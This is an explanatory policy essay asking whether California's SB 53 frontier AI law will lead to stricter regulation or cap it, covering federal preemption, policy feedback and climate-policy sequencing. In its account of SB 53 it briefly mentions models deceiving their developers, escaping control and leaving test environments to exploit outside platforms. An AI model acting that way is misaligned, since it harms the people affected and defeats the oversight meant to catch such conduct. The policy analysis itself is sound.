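# Do incremental AI rules lead to stronger regulation or become its limit?

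## What the first frontier AI laws require, and what a ratchet and a ceiling are

Frontier AI laws place duties on the few companies that train the largest and most capable AI models. The first in the United States was California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note from the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 53 as a follow-up to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

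SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. It does not set a level of safety that any model must reach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators in its September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

A law like SB 53 could make a real safety standard more likely or less likely. Suppose that in 2028 a California senator proposes banning the release of any model that gives expert help with biological weapons. SB 53 might help her, because the state would by then have at least two years of incident reports and an office used to reading them. It might also hurt her if colleagues argue that California already has an AI safety law, or if Congress has copied SB 53 into federal law and barred states from requiring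 more.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table follows the statute's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

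| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one and comply with it; review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use, a way to make contact | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
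| Risks from models in use inside the company | None | Summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against, or gagging of, staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates to the person reporting |
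| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only the Attorney General can bring |

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

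The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model might become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, and the protection of model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the model). A developer that breaks its own published framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that hides an incident. But the developer writes the framework, so it can limit what it commits to. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant, and could drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy.

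The definition of an incident is narrow too. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a developer would often not have to report a model that broke into another company's servers but injured nobody. That gap matters because *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent cases in which models left their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

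Several of these limits were concessions to the bill's opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend new definitions every year from 2027, which the legislature need not adopt. Anthropic supported the bill, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and the Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

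The audits are the most telling loss. SB 53 grew out of an expert study that Newsom commissioned after his veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "trust but verify", in which companies disclose information and outsiders check it. The statute made the disclosure mandatory but left most of the checking for later. The experts also warned that early design choices create lasting path dependencies, which both supporters and critics of a modest first law can cite.

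Another late amendment bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it applies retroactively to any adopted since January 1, 2025. San Francisco, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore cannot make such rules stricter than the state's.

### Ratchet, ceiling and rollback

A ratchet is a sequence in which one rule makes a stricter later rule more likely and a retreat less likely. A rule can have one of these effects without the other. A disclosure law, for example, might be very hard to repeal but not make stricter rules more likely.

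A ceiling is a rule that becomes the strictest one obtainable. It is legal when a higher level of government has taken away the power to go further, as has happened to San Francisco. It is political when the legislature keeps that power but lacks the will to use it, perhaps because members regard the subject as settled, or because the campaigners who won the first law have no money or allies left for a second. A bad enough accident can lift a political ceiling within weeks, while a legal one stays until the higher government changes its law or a court reads that law narrowly. A political ceiling can also become a legal one. If Congress can agree on nothing stronger than disclosure, it may enact disclosure and bar the states from exceeding it.

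Rollback means weakening or repealing a rule after it has passed. The cuts to SB 53 in the summer of 2025 do not count because they were made before the bill passed.

These terms are neutral. Someone who thinks strict AI rules would do more harm than good has good reason to want a ceiling.

### How federal law displaces state law

Legal ceilings usually come from preemption, in which federal law displaces state law or state law displaces local law. Federal preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. To see how preemption works, suppose a state passes a Testing Act that forbids a developer to release a frontier model until a licensed laboratory has tested it for thirty days and found it safe.

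Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and the wording determines how much state law is displaced. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, explains the usual phrases. A federal law that displaced state laws "related to" AI safety would very probably displace the Testing Act. One that displaced state rules only where federal regulations were already "covering" the subject would spare the Act until a federal agency had substantially dealt with testing before release. Many statutes forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court applies that phrase even where a company could easily obey both sets of rules. Such a statute would displace the Testing Act even if no federal law forbade testing. A state law that merely repeated the federal duty would survive, and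 the state could let injured people sue for damages over a breach of it.

Implied preemption needs no such clause, because courts infer it from a federal law's structure and purpose. It comes in two forms:

- *Field preemption.* Federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states. Nuclear safety is an example. If Congress built a comparable licensing system for AI, the Testing Act would go even if it contradicted nothing in that system.
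- *Conflict preemption.* Either a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law stands in the way of what Congress wanted. If a federal law ordered developers to replace a dangerously flawed model within two days, the thirty-day test would make obedience to both impossible. If Congress had merely meant to leave release decisions to companies that disclose their risks, a court could still treat the Testing Act as an obstacle to that aim.

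Courts sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not intend to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently.

The most important distinction for AI law is between floor and ceiling preemption. Floor preemption displaces only state rules that are weaker than the federal law. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states protect their water more strictly than the federal standard but not less. Ceiling preemption forbids states from requiring more than the federal law does. A federal disclosure law with floor preemption would leave the Testing Act in force, but one with ceiling preemption would override it.

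A floor guards against too little regulation and a ceiling against too much, but Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that they also differ in who can act later. A floor lets other legislatures and courts add to a rule that turns out to be weak or dated, whereas a ceiling leaves the whole decision to one institution at one time, subject to the information and lobbying of that time. He also reports the reply of free-market advocates, who want a single final decision so that manufacturers can plan. One drawback of floors is that companies often face several lawmakers at once, as Buzbee (2009) notes in *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional Diversity*.

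Congress can also bar state rules without making any of its own. The main example in *Null Preemption* (Nash, 2010) is greenhouse gases from car exhaust. The Environmental Protection Agency argued that it had no authority to regulate them. After the Supreme Court rejected that argument, the agency still issued no rule and refused to let states regulate the gases. If Congress barred state AI rules in this way, the Testing Act would be blocked and nothing would replace it. Nash thinks this is rarely justified, because a federal government that sees no need for a rule must still explain why a state may not judge otherwise.

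A savings clause softens preemption by listing the state laws and lawsuits that a preemptive statute leaves alone. If the clause named state testing requirements, the Testing Act would be safe from the statute's express ban. If it provided only that obeying federal law does not excuse a company from liability, people harmed by a model might still sue, but the testing requirement itself would get no protection. Even those lawsuits could still fail. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on such a clause to hold that a car safety statute did not expressly bar injury claims, but then held that the statute barred them by implication.

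A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If the Testing Act had one, opponents could end the Act without a majority, as long as the legislature failed to renew it. A sunset clause in a federal ban on state AI laws would make the ceiling temporary, and the state could enforce its Testing Act again once the ban lapsed.

### Three positions, and what could decide between them

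Supporters of the ratchet view think a modest law produces the evidence and institutions that stricter laws depend on. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 a critical first step that should not be "the final chapter". Others fear that such laws use up political will and give Congress a weak text to enact as the national limit. A third camp wants a national limit because they think one rule for the whole country is better than fifty.

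ARI does not fit neatly into any of these. It calls SB 53 a good first step for transparency but objects to it as a federal standard. Part of its reason is that California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and can fix its mistakes, while Congress may need years to amend a law even when most members agree that it should. If that is right, SB 53's text could be a step on a ratchet as California law but become a ceiling if Congress enacted it.

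Counting later laws is not enough to tell a ratchet from a ceiling. If the first law acted as a ratchet, there should be evidence of how it led to stricter ones, such as legislators drafting a standard from incident reports that the first law produced, or companies dropping their opposition because they already comply with most of the new bill. Evidence of a legal ceiling is easier to find because the preemption clause is in the text of the law. A political ceiling is the hardest to document because its main effect is to keep bills from being introduced. The best evidence would be a stricter bill that failed while legislators said the existing law was enough.

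Even when a strong law clearly follows a weak one, the strong law might have come anyway. California shows how hard this is to rule out. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November the state recommended its own baseline safety standards, mandatory outside testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. This looks like a ratchet turning within fourteen months. But Newsom attributes the proposals to recent incidents, which might have prompted even a state with no AI law to act. His office also has an interest in presenting the proposals as the next stage of a framework he signed.

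Another explanation for any stricter law that follows SB 53 is that demand for strict rules already existed. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, before SB 53, and the same demand could have produced both the modest law and whatever follows it. The ceiling view has a similar problem. SB 1047 failed before there was a modest law to crowd it out, so if the next strict bill also fails, SB 53 may not be the reason.

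No one can observe what would have happened without SB 53, but dates and documents can rule out some explanations. The first public summary of incidents under the law is not due until January 2027, so it cannot have influenced anyone in November 2026. But the Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential reports, and the agency that wrote the recommendations consulted it. If those reports changed what the agency proposed, the law acted as a ratchet, and a later account of the drafting could show this. It also helps to compare SB 53 with other laws, particularly weak first laws in older industries, which had decades to lead to stronger regulation or block it.

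## The case that early rules lead to stronger ones

People who expect SB 53 to lead to stricter rules rely on a claim from political science that a new law changes who takes part in politics and what they want. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in a 1935 book on tariff lobbying that "new policies create a new politics". A tariff, for instance, gives the producers it protects a reason to organize in its defense, so they have a stronger lobby in the next fight over tariffs.

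Political scientists now call this policy feedback. Feedback is self-reinforcing if a policy builds support for keeping or extending it, and self-undermining if the policy erodes that support. People who hold the ratchet view of AI law expect early rules to produce self-reinforcing feedback.

### Resource effects and interpretive effects

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, sorted the ways policies change politics into two groups. One group, resource effects, comes from the money, access and incentives a policy provides. After the American Civil War, for example, Congress made pensions for Union veterans more generous, and the veterans then organized to demand further increases.

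Even a weak policy can have such effects if it comes early enough. In the early 1960s the federal government helped set up a network of state commissions on women, which did little more than subsidize communication within the women's movement. The commissions still influenced which organizations grew, because few existed yet. Pierson expects feedback to matter most in fields like this, where the first groups to form gain a lasting advantage. AI safety is partly such a field, although the companies the laws cover are already rich and well organized.

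Resource effects can also lock a policy in. Since 1939, American workers' Social Security contributions have paid the pensions of people already retired. A switch to private savings would therefore make one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. This is partly why President Reagan could not restructure the system. Lock-in of this kind explains why a policy is hard to repeal, but not why it would become stronger.

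Interpretive effects work through what people know and believe. After British and Swedish officials used social insurance to cover one risk to people's incomes, they tended to see it as the natural answer to others. But people can also learn to dislike a policy. The Civil War pensions in the United States created a lobby for more spending, yet middle-class reformers saw them as corrupt patronage, and their distrust held back federal social spending until the 1930s.

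Pierson thought such cases were persuasive illustrations but did not prove very much, since nobody knew how common the effects were or when to expect them.

### How a modest AI law could lead to a stricter one

AI companies themselves might come to want more regulation. Suppose one developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons, and spends millions of dollars doing so, while a rival promises almost nothing. SB 53 allows both. The first developer now has a commercial reason to support a law that makes the tests compulsory. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, used a similar argument for the bill itself. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), he described it as writing the leading developers' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field". However, once its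 rivals have to run the same tests, the first developer has no commercial reason to support anything stricter.

Auditors and compliance firms have a more lasting interest in stronger rules because they earn more when the law requires more checking. The closest parallel in Pierson's work is AARP, the American lobby for older people. Gaps in their health coverage let AARP sell them insurance, which attracted members and helped make it unusually powerful. SB 53 creates little such business because it does not require audits, though California's two auditor laws of September 2026 may create more. But auditors profit from more audits whether or not those audits make anyone safer.

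Officials may also get used to oversight. After a developer has sent the state regular risk summaries for five years, its warnings that oversight will ruin the industry are less believable, and a legislator who proposes mandatory testing is amending a familiar law. The public's expectations would be harder to change this way. Pierson, following the political scientist Douglas Arnold, argues that voters react to a policy only when they notice a result and can trace it to a government decision. Few voters will read a safety framework, and nobody can see a catastrophe that a law prevented.

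Finally, a first law makes its own gaps easier to find. SB 53 introduced a definition of a critical safety incident, which a legislator can now propose to extend to break-ins that injure nobody. Bommasani and colleagues expect incident reports to help too, because officials can compare the reported harms with agencies' existing powers and see where agencies need new ones.

### Sequencing in climate policy

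The most developed research on this question concerns climate change. Many economists think the cheapest way to cut emissions is to price carbon through a tax or a market in emission permits. Voters and industries often resist carbon pricing, so governments have tended to start with other policies.

Jonas Meckling and colleagues examined this pattern in *Science* in 2015. According to E&E News' *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*, they found that 54 countries, states and provinces had some form of carbon pricing by 2013. About two-thirds of these had previously adopted a feed-in tariff, which guarantees renewable generators a price for their power, or a renewable portfolio standard, which requires utilities to get a share of their electricity from renewables. Meckling's explanation is that support for renewable energy creates companies that profit from cutting emissions, and those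 companies join the coalition for stronger climate policy. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, a 2017 paper by Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner, also notes that most green innovation and industrial policies came before direct carbon pricing.

This precedent fits SB 53 awkwardly. Grist's *Want a global carbon price* quotes Meckling and his co-authors arguing that economic benefits help policy along "in a way that penalizing industrial polluters does not". Their sequence starts with a benefit and moves to a burden, whereas the AI sequence would start with a light burden and move to a heavier one. A disclosure duty creates no industry comparable to solar power. Mandatory audits would be a closer match, because they would at least give auditors a new source of income.

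*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) sets out the theory more generally. It defines a "ratcheting-up" sequence as one in which an early policy removes a barrier to stricter policy by changing institutions, interests or technology, and stricter policy then follows. A "ratcheting-out" sequence extends a policy to more sectors or places. A developer that wants its rivals bound by its own practices mostly promotes ratcheting out.

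They describe four kinds of barrier, drawing on California and Germany. They do not discuss AI, but each barrier has a plausible counterpart there.

| Barrier | Climate example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | German demand for solar panels helped to bring down their price | Repeated use makes safety tests cheaper |
| Opposition from established interests | Subsidies create renewable energy companies that lobby for climate policy | Auditors and safety firms lobby for testing rules |
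| Weak or hostile institutions | In 2002 Germany moved renewable energy from its economics ministry to its environment ministry, where no other ministry could easily block it | State staff learn to assess incident reports |
| Free riding by other jurisdictions | Other states can adopt California's stricter vehicle emission standards, which have repeatedly pushed federal standards up | Other states copy a frontier AI law |

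In this model, removing one barrier lets policy tighten only until it reaches the next barrier. Cheap, reliable safety tests would not lead to a state testing law if Congress had barred states from passing one. California's vehicle standards could make federal rules stricter only because the Clean Air Act lets the state ask for permission to exceed federal standards.

An early policy can also create a new barrier to stronger regulation. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies became significant opponents of stricter carbon pricing because it would have replaced the subsidies they depended on. AI companies and auditors that build their business around SB 53 could similarly resist a law that would make their work obsolete.

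The broadest statistical study is *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), by Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff. They used a database of national climate policies in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and sorted the policies into eight types, such as regulation, subsidies, voluntary agreements and carbon pricing. They then noted when each country first used each type in each of six sectors.

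To find the usual order, they compared the types in pairs. For types X and Y they calculated

share of X adoptions preceded by Y = (cases where Y was in place by the year before X) ÷ (all cases where X was adopted)

and then the same share with X and Y exchanged. The larger share shows which type usually comes first. In the United States, regulation came before voluntary agreements in three of the six sectors, and both began in the same year in the other three. The shares are therefore 0.5 and 0, and regulation counts as the earlier type.

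The sample included 15 countries that had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. When these countries were pooled, carbon pricing was the last type of policy adopted in every sector. Individually, 12 of the 15 also adopted it last. Countries with a wider range of earlier policies tended to start with a higher carbon price, although that result was less robust.

The sample of fifteen countries is small, and it is effectively smaller because Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom all count as adopters in 2003 through a single European Union decision to create a permit market. The study also leaves out Denmark, Finland, Norway, Poland and Sweden for lack of complete data. These countries were among the first to price carbon, so they are the most likely to have done so before adopting other policies.

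### Who applies the argument to AI

"Trust but verify" is the nearest thing AI policy has to a theory of sequencing. Bommasani and colleagues describe what they call an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may adopt useless rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. Their answer includes "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules on disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting that give lawmakers better information for their next decision. They did not endorse any particular bill.

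Ziosi and her twelve co-authors in the Carnegie group apply this reasoning to SB 53 a year after it passed. They expect the evidence the law generates to inform later policy, including federal policy, and credit it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. They recommend that California next build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about enough serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

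This is an argument for better-informed rules, which need not be stricter. If five years of reports showed few serious incidents, the same reasoning would support leaving SB 53 alone or even trimming it. The argument points to stronger rules only if the evidence turns out to be alarming. The Carnegie paper predicts that it will, with incidents becoming more frequent and more consequential as AI improves.

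The two reports are also less independent than they look. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first and helped write the second. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which supported SB 53.

Senator Scott Wiener made a more limited case for the bill in July 2025, saying that it struck "the right balance" between innovation and guardrails. He did not present it as a first step toward stricter rules, but this is weak evidence of what he hoped for, because the governor had vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, less than a year before, and talk of a next step could have lost him votes.

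### Are the successful sequences picked after the fact?

The strongest objection is that anyone who traces a strict law backward will find weaker laws before it, because governments nearly always try easier measures first. The order alone is therefore weak evidence of cause. Carbon Tax Center's *Will Renewables Tip the U.S. into Taxing Carbon* (2015) raised this objection to the *Science* paper, arguing that renewable energy policies did not necessarily have to come before carbon pricing just because they did. Some governments may have chosen subsidies in the hope of never needing a carbon price.

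Counting only the governments that priced carbon also leaves out those that didn't. Suppose 60 of 90 governments without a carbon price had also supported renewable energy. That share would be two-thirds, the same as among the 54 with a carbon price, so knowing that a government had supported renewables would not help predict whether it would later price carbon. Researchers recognize this problem. Pahle and colleagues call their accounts of California and Germany "a posteriori explanations". In the journal version of *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier and his co-authors say that sequencing had become an influential narrative "without much evidence" beyond selected cases.

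The best reply is to compare the successes with the failures, as Linsenmeier and colleagues did. They matched each country that adopted a carbon price with a randomly chosen country that had not yet done so, repeating the draw 1,000 times. On average, the adopters had already used about 11 more of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector, a statistically significant difference. So earlier policies do seem to be more common where a carbon price follows.

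That answers the objection that the evidence counts only successes, but it doesn't establish cause. The relationship became weaker and less certain when the researchers controlled for national characteristics such as income, education and fossil fuel reserves. Some countries may be more willing to adopt climate policies of all kinds, just as California may be more willing to regulate AI. The causation could even run backward if a government that already plans to price carbon subsidizes clean energy first to ease the transition.

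Pahle and colleagues suggest a more demanding test. Someone who claims that one policy led to a stricter one should identify the barrier to the stricter policy, show how the first policy lowered it, and show that the stricter policy followed as a result. Supporters of SB 53 could avoid choosing a barrier in hindsight by naming it now. For instance, they might predict that incident reports will persuade legislators who voted against mandatory testing to support it, then check whether those legislators change their votes and cite the reports.

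Without a prediction of this kind, the theory is hard to refute. Linsenmeier and colleagues found that countries took between 5 and 18 years on average to move from other climate policies to a carbon price. They also found that several large emitters without a carbon price had already used as many types of policy as the adopters. Those countries could be about to adopt a carbon price or could have reached a ceiling, and the data fit both explanations.

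## The case that early rules become the limit

A law can be popular and very hard to repeal without leading to a stronger one. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), give the example of Medicare, the public health insurance that Congress created for older Americans in 1965. Some of its sponsors hoped it would lead to coverage for other groups, but it did not, even though it has had consistent support in Congress since.

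The political scientist Andrea Campbell blames what she calls "half solutions" for the failure of the United States to insure everyone. Medicare and Medicaid covered older people and poor people, two of the groups that private insurers find hardest to serve, which removed much of the pressure for universal coverage. Health insurers also had a reason to fight any extension of Medicare, because it would have taken their customers.

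SB 53 could become a half solution too. It addresses the complaint that AI companies keep their safety practices secret, which is one of the easiest to explain to voters. A campaign for mandatory testing would then have to start from a more technical complaint.

Medicare does not prove that early measures become the limit, however. National health insurance had failed in Congress before Medicare, so a partial program may have been all that could pass.

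### Laws that lose their supporters

Jacobs and Weaver (2015), in *When Policies Undo Themselves*, describe three ways in which a policy can erode its own support:

- It imposes losses that organized groups did not foresee.
- Politicians draw attention to its costs, knowing that voters tend to mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain.
- More alternatives come into view, so people stop treating the policy as the only realistic choice.

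Groups are most likely to suffer unforeseen losses when they accept a policy for its short-term benefits, or when last-minute compromises have effects nobody worked out. For example, some American utilities and fossil fuel companies stepped up their opposition to state clean energy laws only after realizing how much those laws could cost them. An AI developer that accepted SB 53 because it looked cheap might do the same after its first large fine.

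But Jacobs and Weaver set out to explain major policy changes, which can go in either direction. If Californians came to see SB 53 as useless, they might repeal it or replace it with a testing law. For SB 53 to become a ceiling, legislators would have to be satisfied enough with it to discuss only small repairs, which could happen if it works tolerably well. In an earlier working paper, *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* (2010), Jacobs and Weaver questioned the assumption that positive feedback keeps policies stable while negative feedback changes them.

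Patashnik's earlier book, *Reforms at Risk* (2008), follows six American reforms after they passed. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, explains that these reforms served the general public and had no powerful interest groups behind them. The ones that lasted broke up the network of officials and lobbies that had run the field, and gave new groups a stake in the result. Others eroded, such as the Tax Reform Act of 1986. It closed loopholes to make taxes simpler and more neutral, but President George H. W. Bush soon pushed for new corporate loopholes.

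SB 53 resembles the tax reform more than Medicare. Its benefits are spread thinly over everyone, while its costs fall on a few companies. In September 2025 the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, counted five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. SB 53 pays no one directly, so it has no group of beneficiaries like Medicare's seniors.

Its opponents, by contrast, are well organized. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a political fund that tried to weaken New York's AI safety bill, according to a San Francisco Public Press investigation. Patashnik notes in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that policies can create this kind of organized opposition as well as support.

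### Why companies ask for federal law

Industries that dislike regulation sometimes ask Congress for it. In 1985 Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that such requests helped produce the first significant federal air pollution laws. Car makers and the soft coal industry faced state rules that were becoming stricter and threatened to conflict with one another, so both industries sought a uniform federal standard that would displace them.

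DeShazo and Freeman, in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), call this "defensive preemption" and apply the idea to climate change. When states began to limit greenhouse gases, industry asked Congress for uniform rules, and environmentalists also went to Congress because they thought the state measures fell short. DeShazo and Freeman expected this shared demand to produce a federal law soon, probably with a market in emission permits. But state laws can lead both sides to want federal legislation while they still disagree about what it should contain, and Congress has still not created such a market.

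In *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, Johnston (2014) offers a different account of the air pollution laws. He argues that older, heavily developed states were already moving toward regulation and gained a competitive advantage by imposing minimum standards on less polluted states. It therefore matters who seeks federal rules, because pressure from states like these leads to a federal floor, while defensive preemption leads to a ceiling.

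An example with invented figures shows why a company might want a ceiling. Suppose a disclosure law costs an AI developer $20 million a year. A state Testing Act, like the one imagined earlier, would cost it $200 million a year, including disclosure. The developer puts the probability that one large state will pass the Testing Act at *p*.

If no law is in force, the developer's expected cost is *p* × $200 million. A federal disclosure law that bars anything stricter would cost it $20 million for certain. The developer prefers the federal law when

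*p* × 200 > 20, which means *p* > 10 percent.

The calculation changes once a state has already passed a disclosure law. The table gives the developer's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars.

| Laws in force | *p* = 5 percent | *p* = 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
| State disclosure law | 29 | 65 |
| Federal disclosure law, stricter state laws allowed | 29 | 65 |
| Federal disclosure law, stricter state laws barred | 20 | 20 |

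At 5 percent, a developer that faces no law wants Congress to stay out, because $10 million is less than $20 million. After the state passes its disclosure law, the developer pays the $20 million whatever Congress does. A federal copy of that law adds nothing to its costs, and if it bars stricter state laws, it also removes the risk of the Testing Act. The developer now gains from a federal ceiling at any *p* above zero. A modest state law can thus lead a company that wanted no federal law to lobby for a weak one.

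The table also shows why companies care so much about the preemption clause. A federal floor leaves the developer in the same position as the state disclosure law did.

The threat grows with the number of states that might pass the Testing Act. If ten states each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With a state disclosure law already in force, the developer's expected cost would rise to about $92 million.

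A developer that asks Congress for help risks having Congress impose the testing requirement itself. If a federal Testing Act would cost the same as a state one, the developer should go to Congress only while it thinks Congress is less likely than the states to pass one. Companies therefore have the most reason to seek a federal law when Congress is friendly to them and a mild bill is already available.

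The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Environmental Protection* draws a more hopeful lesson from the early air pollution fights: "industry is better motivated by fear than science". On this reading, state laws are useful because they frighten companies into accepting federal regulation. The quality of that regulation depends on how strong a law the companies fear and how much they can persuade Congress to give them in return.

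### A mild law ready to copy

Legislators rarely write bills from scratch, and SB 53 gives them definitions and duties that the largest companies must already follow. A member of Congress who copies it can claim to be adopting California's own approach while barring California from going further. Congress did something similar with spam when it passed a mild federal law that overrode stricter state ones.

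The main AI example so far is the House discussion draft of June 2026, known as the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft used SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk. The draft would have displaced for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to a document from Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

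The draft was tougher than SB 53 in some respects. Its penalties went up to $1 million per day, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the ceiling argument, in which Congress makes the weakest state law the national limit. But a national limit can be stricter than SB 53 and still rule out the Testing Act.

Opponents of regulation can also use a mild law against stronger bills in other states. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offenses. OpenAI and Leading the Future then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the bill into line with California's SB 53. City & State New York reported that Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the entire bill with wording taken almost verbatim from the California law. The bill's sponsors resisted and preserved stronger accountability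 provisions, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 53 allowed the lobbyists to ask New York to match California, when they would otherwise have had to argue for a weak bill of their own or for no bill.

Opponents can also say that a state has already dealt with the problem. Six weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener, who was by then running for Congress, said he had no plans to update it. Early rules would produce this kind of pause if they acted as a political ceiling. But the pause was short, because California enacted its two AI auditor laws in September 2026.

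### Who makes this case about AI

Several early supporters of SB 53 were unhappy with what its sponsor, Wiener, gave up. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for critical harms that their models caused. When Wiener announced expanded amendments to SB 53, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

The late changes to SB 53's whistleblower protections drew particular criticism. Early drafts covered all employees, not just safety staff, as well as contractors and board members. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning". The San Francisco Public Press found that SB 53 protected fewer people, in fewer circumstances, than federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads.

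The bill's rule on stolen model weights also changed. In July 2025 it required developers to report a theft that could create safety risks. After September 5 it required a report only if someone had been injured or killed. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to civilization, argued that any theft of weights should be treated as a serious warning sign because it makes the entire model insecure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, explained that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away.

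Besides their direct effect on safety, these concessions can hide evidence that the law is too weak. People who think early rules lead to stronger ones expect SB 53 to reveal problems that justify stricter rules. Legislators will hear about fewer of those problems if developers need not report a theft until somebody is hurt and the law does not protect contractors who speak up.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, came closest to calling SB 53 a ceiling. She said that if it were the only AI safety law California ever signed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". She could hold that view and still accept SB 53 as a first law.

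Other critics object to preemption. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said that the June 2026 draft turned the existing floor of state AI law into a federal ceiling. He called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. ARI regards SB 53 as a good first step, so Carson is not against incremental laws. He wants states to remain free to take the next step.

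Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it did too little to justify displacing state laws. He argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". His position could allow a trade in which Congress adopts strong enough protections and the states give up some power. Carson's argument leaves less room for such a trade because it rests on the states' ability to respond to harms nobody has foreseen.

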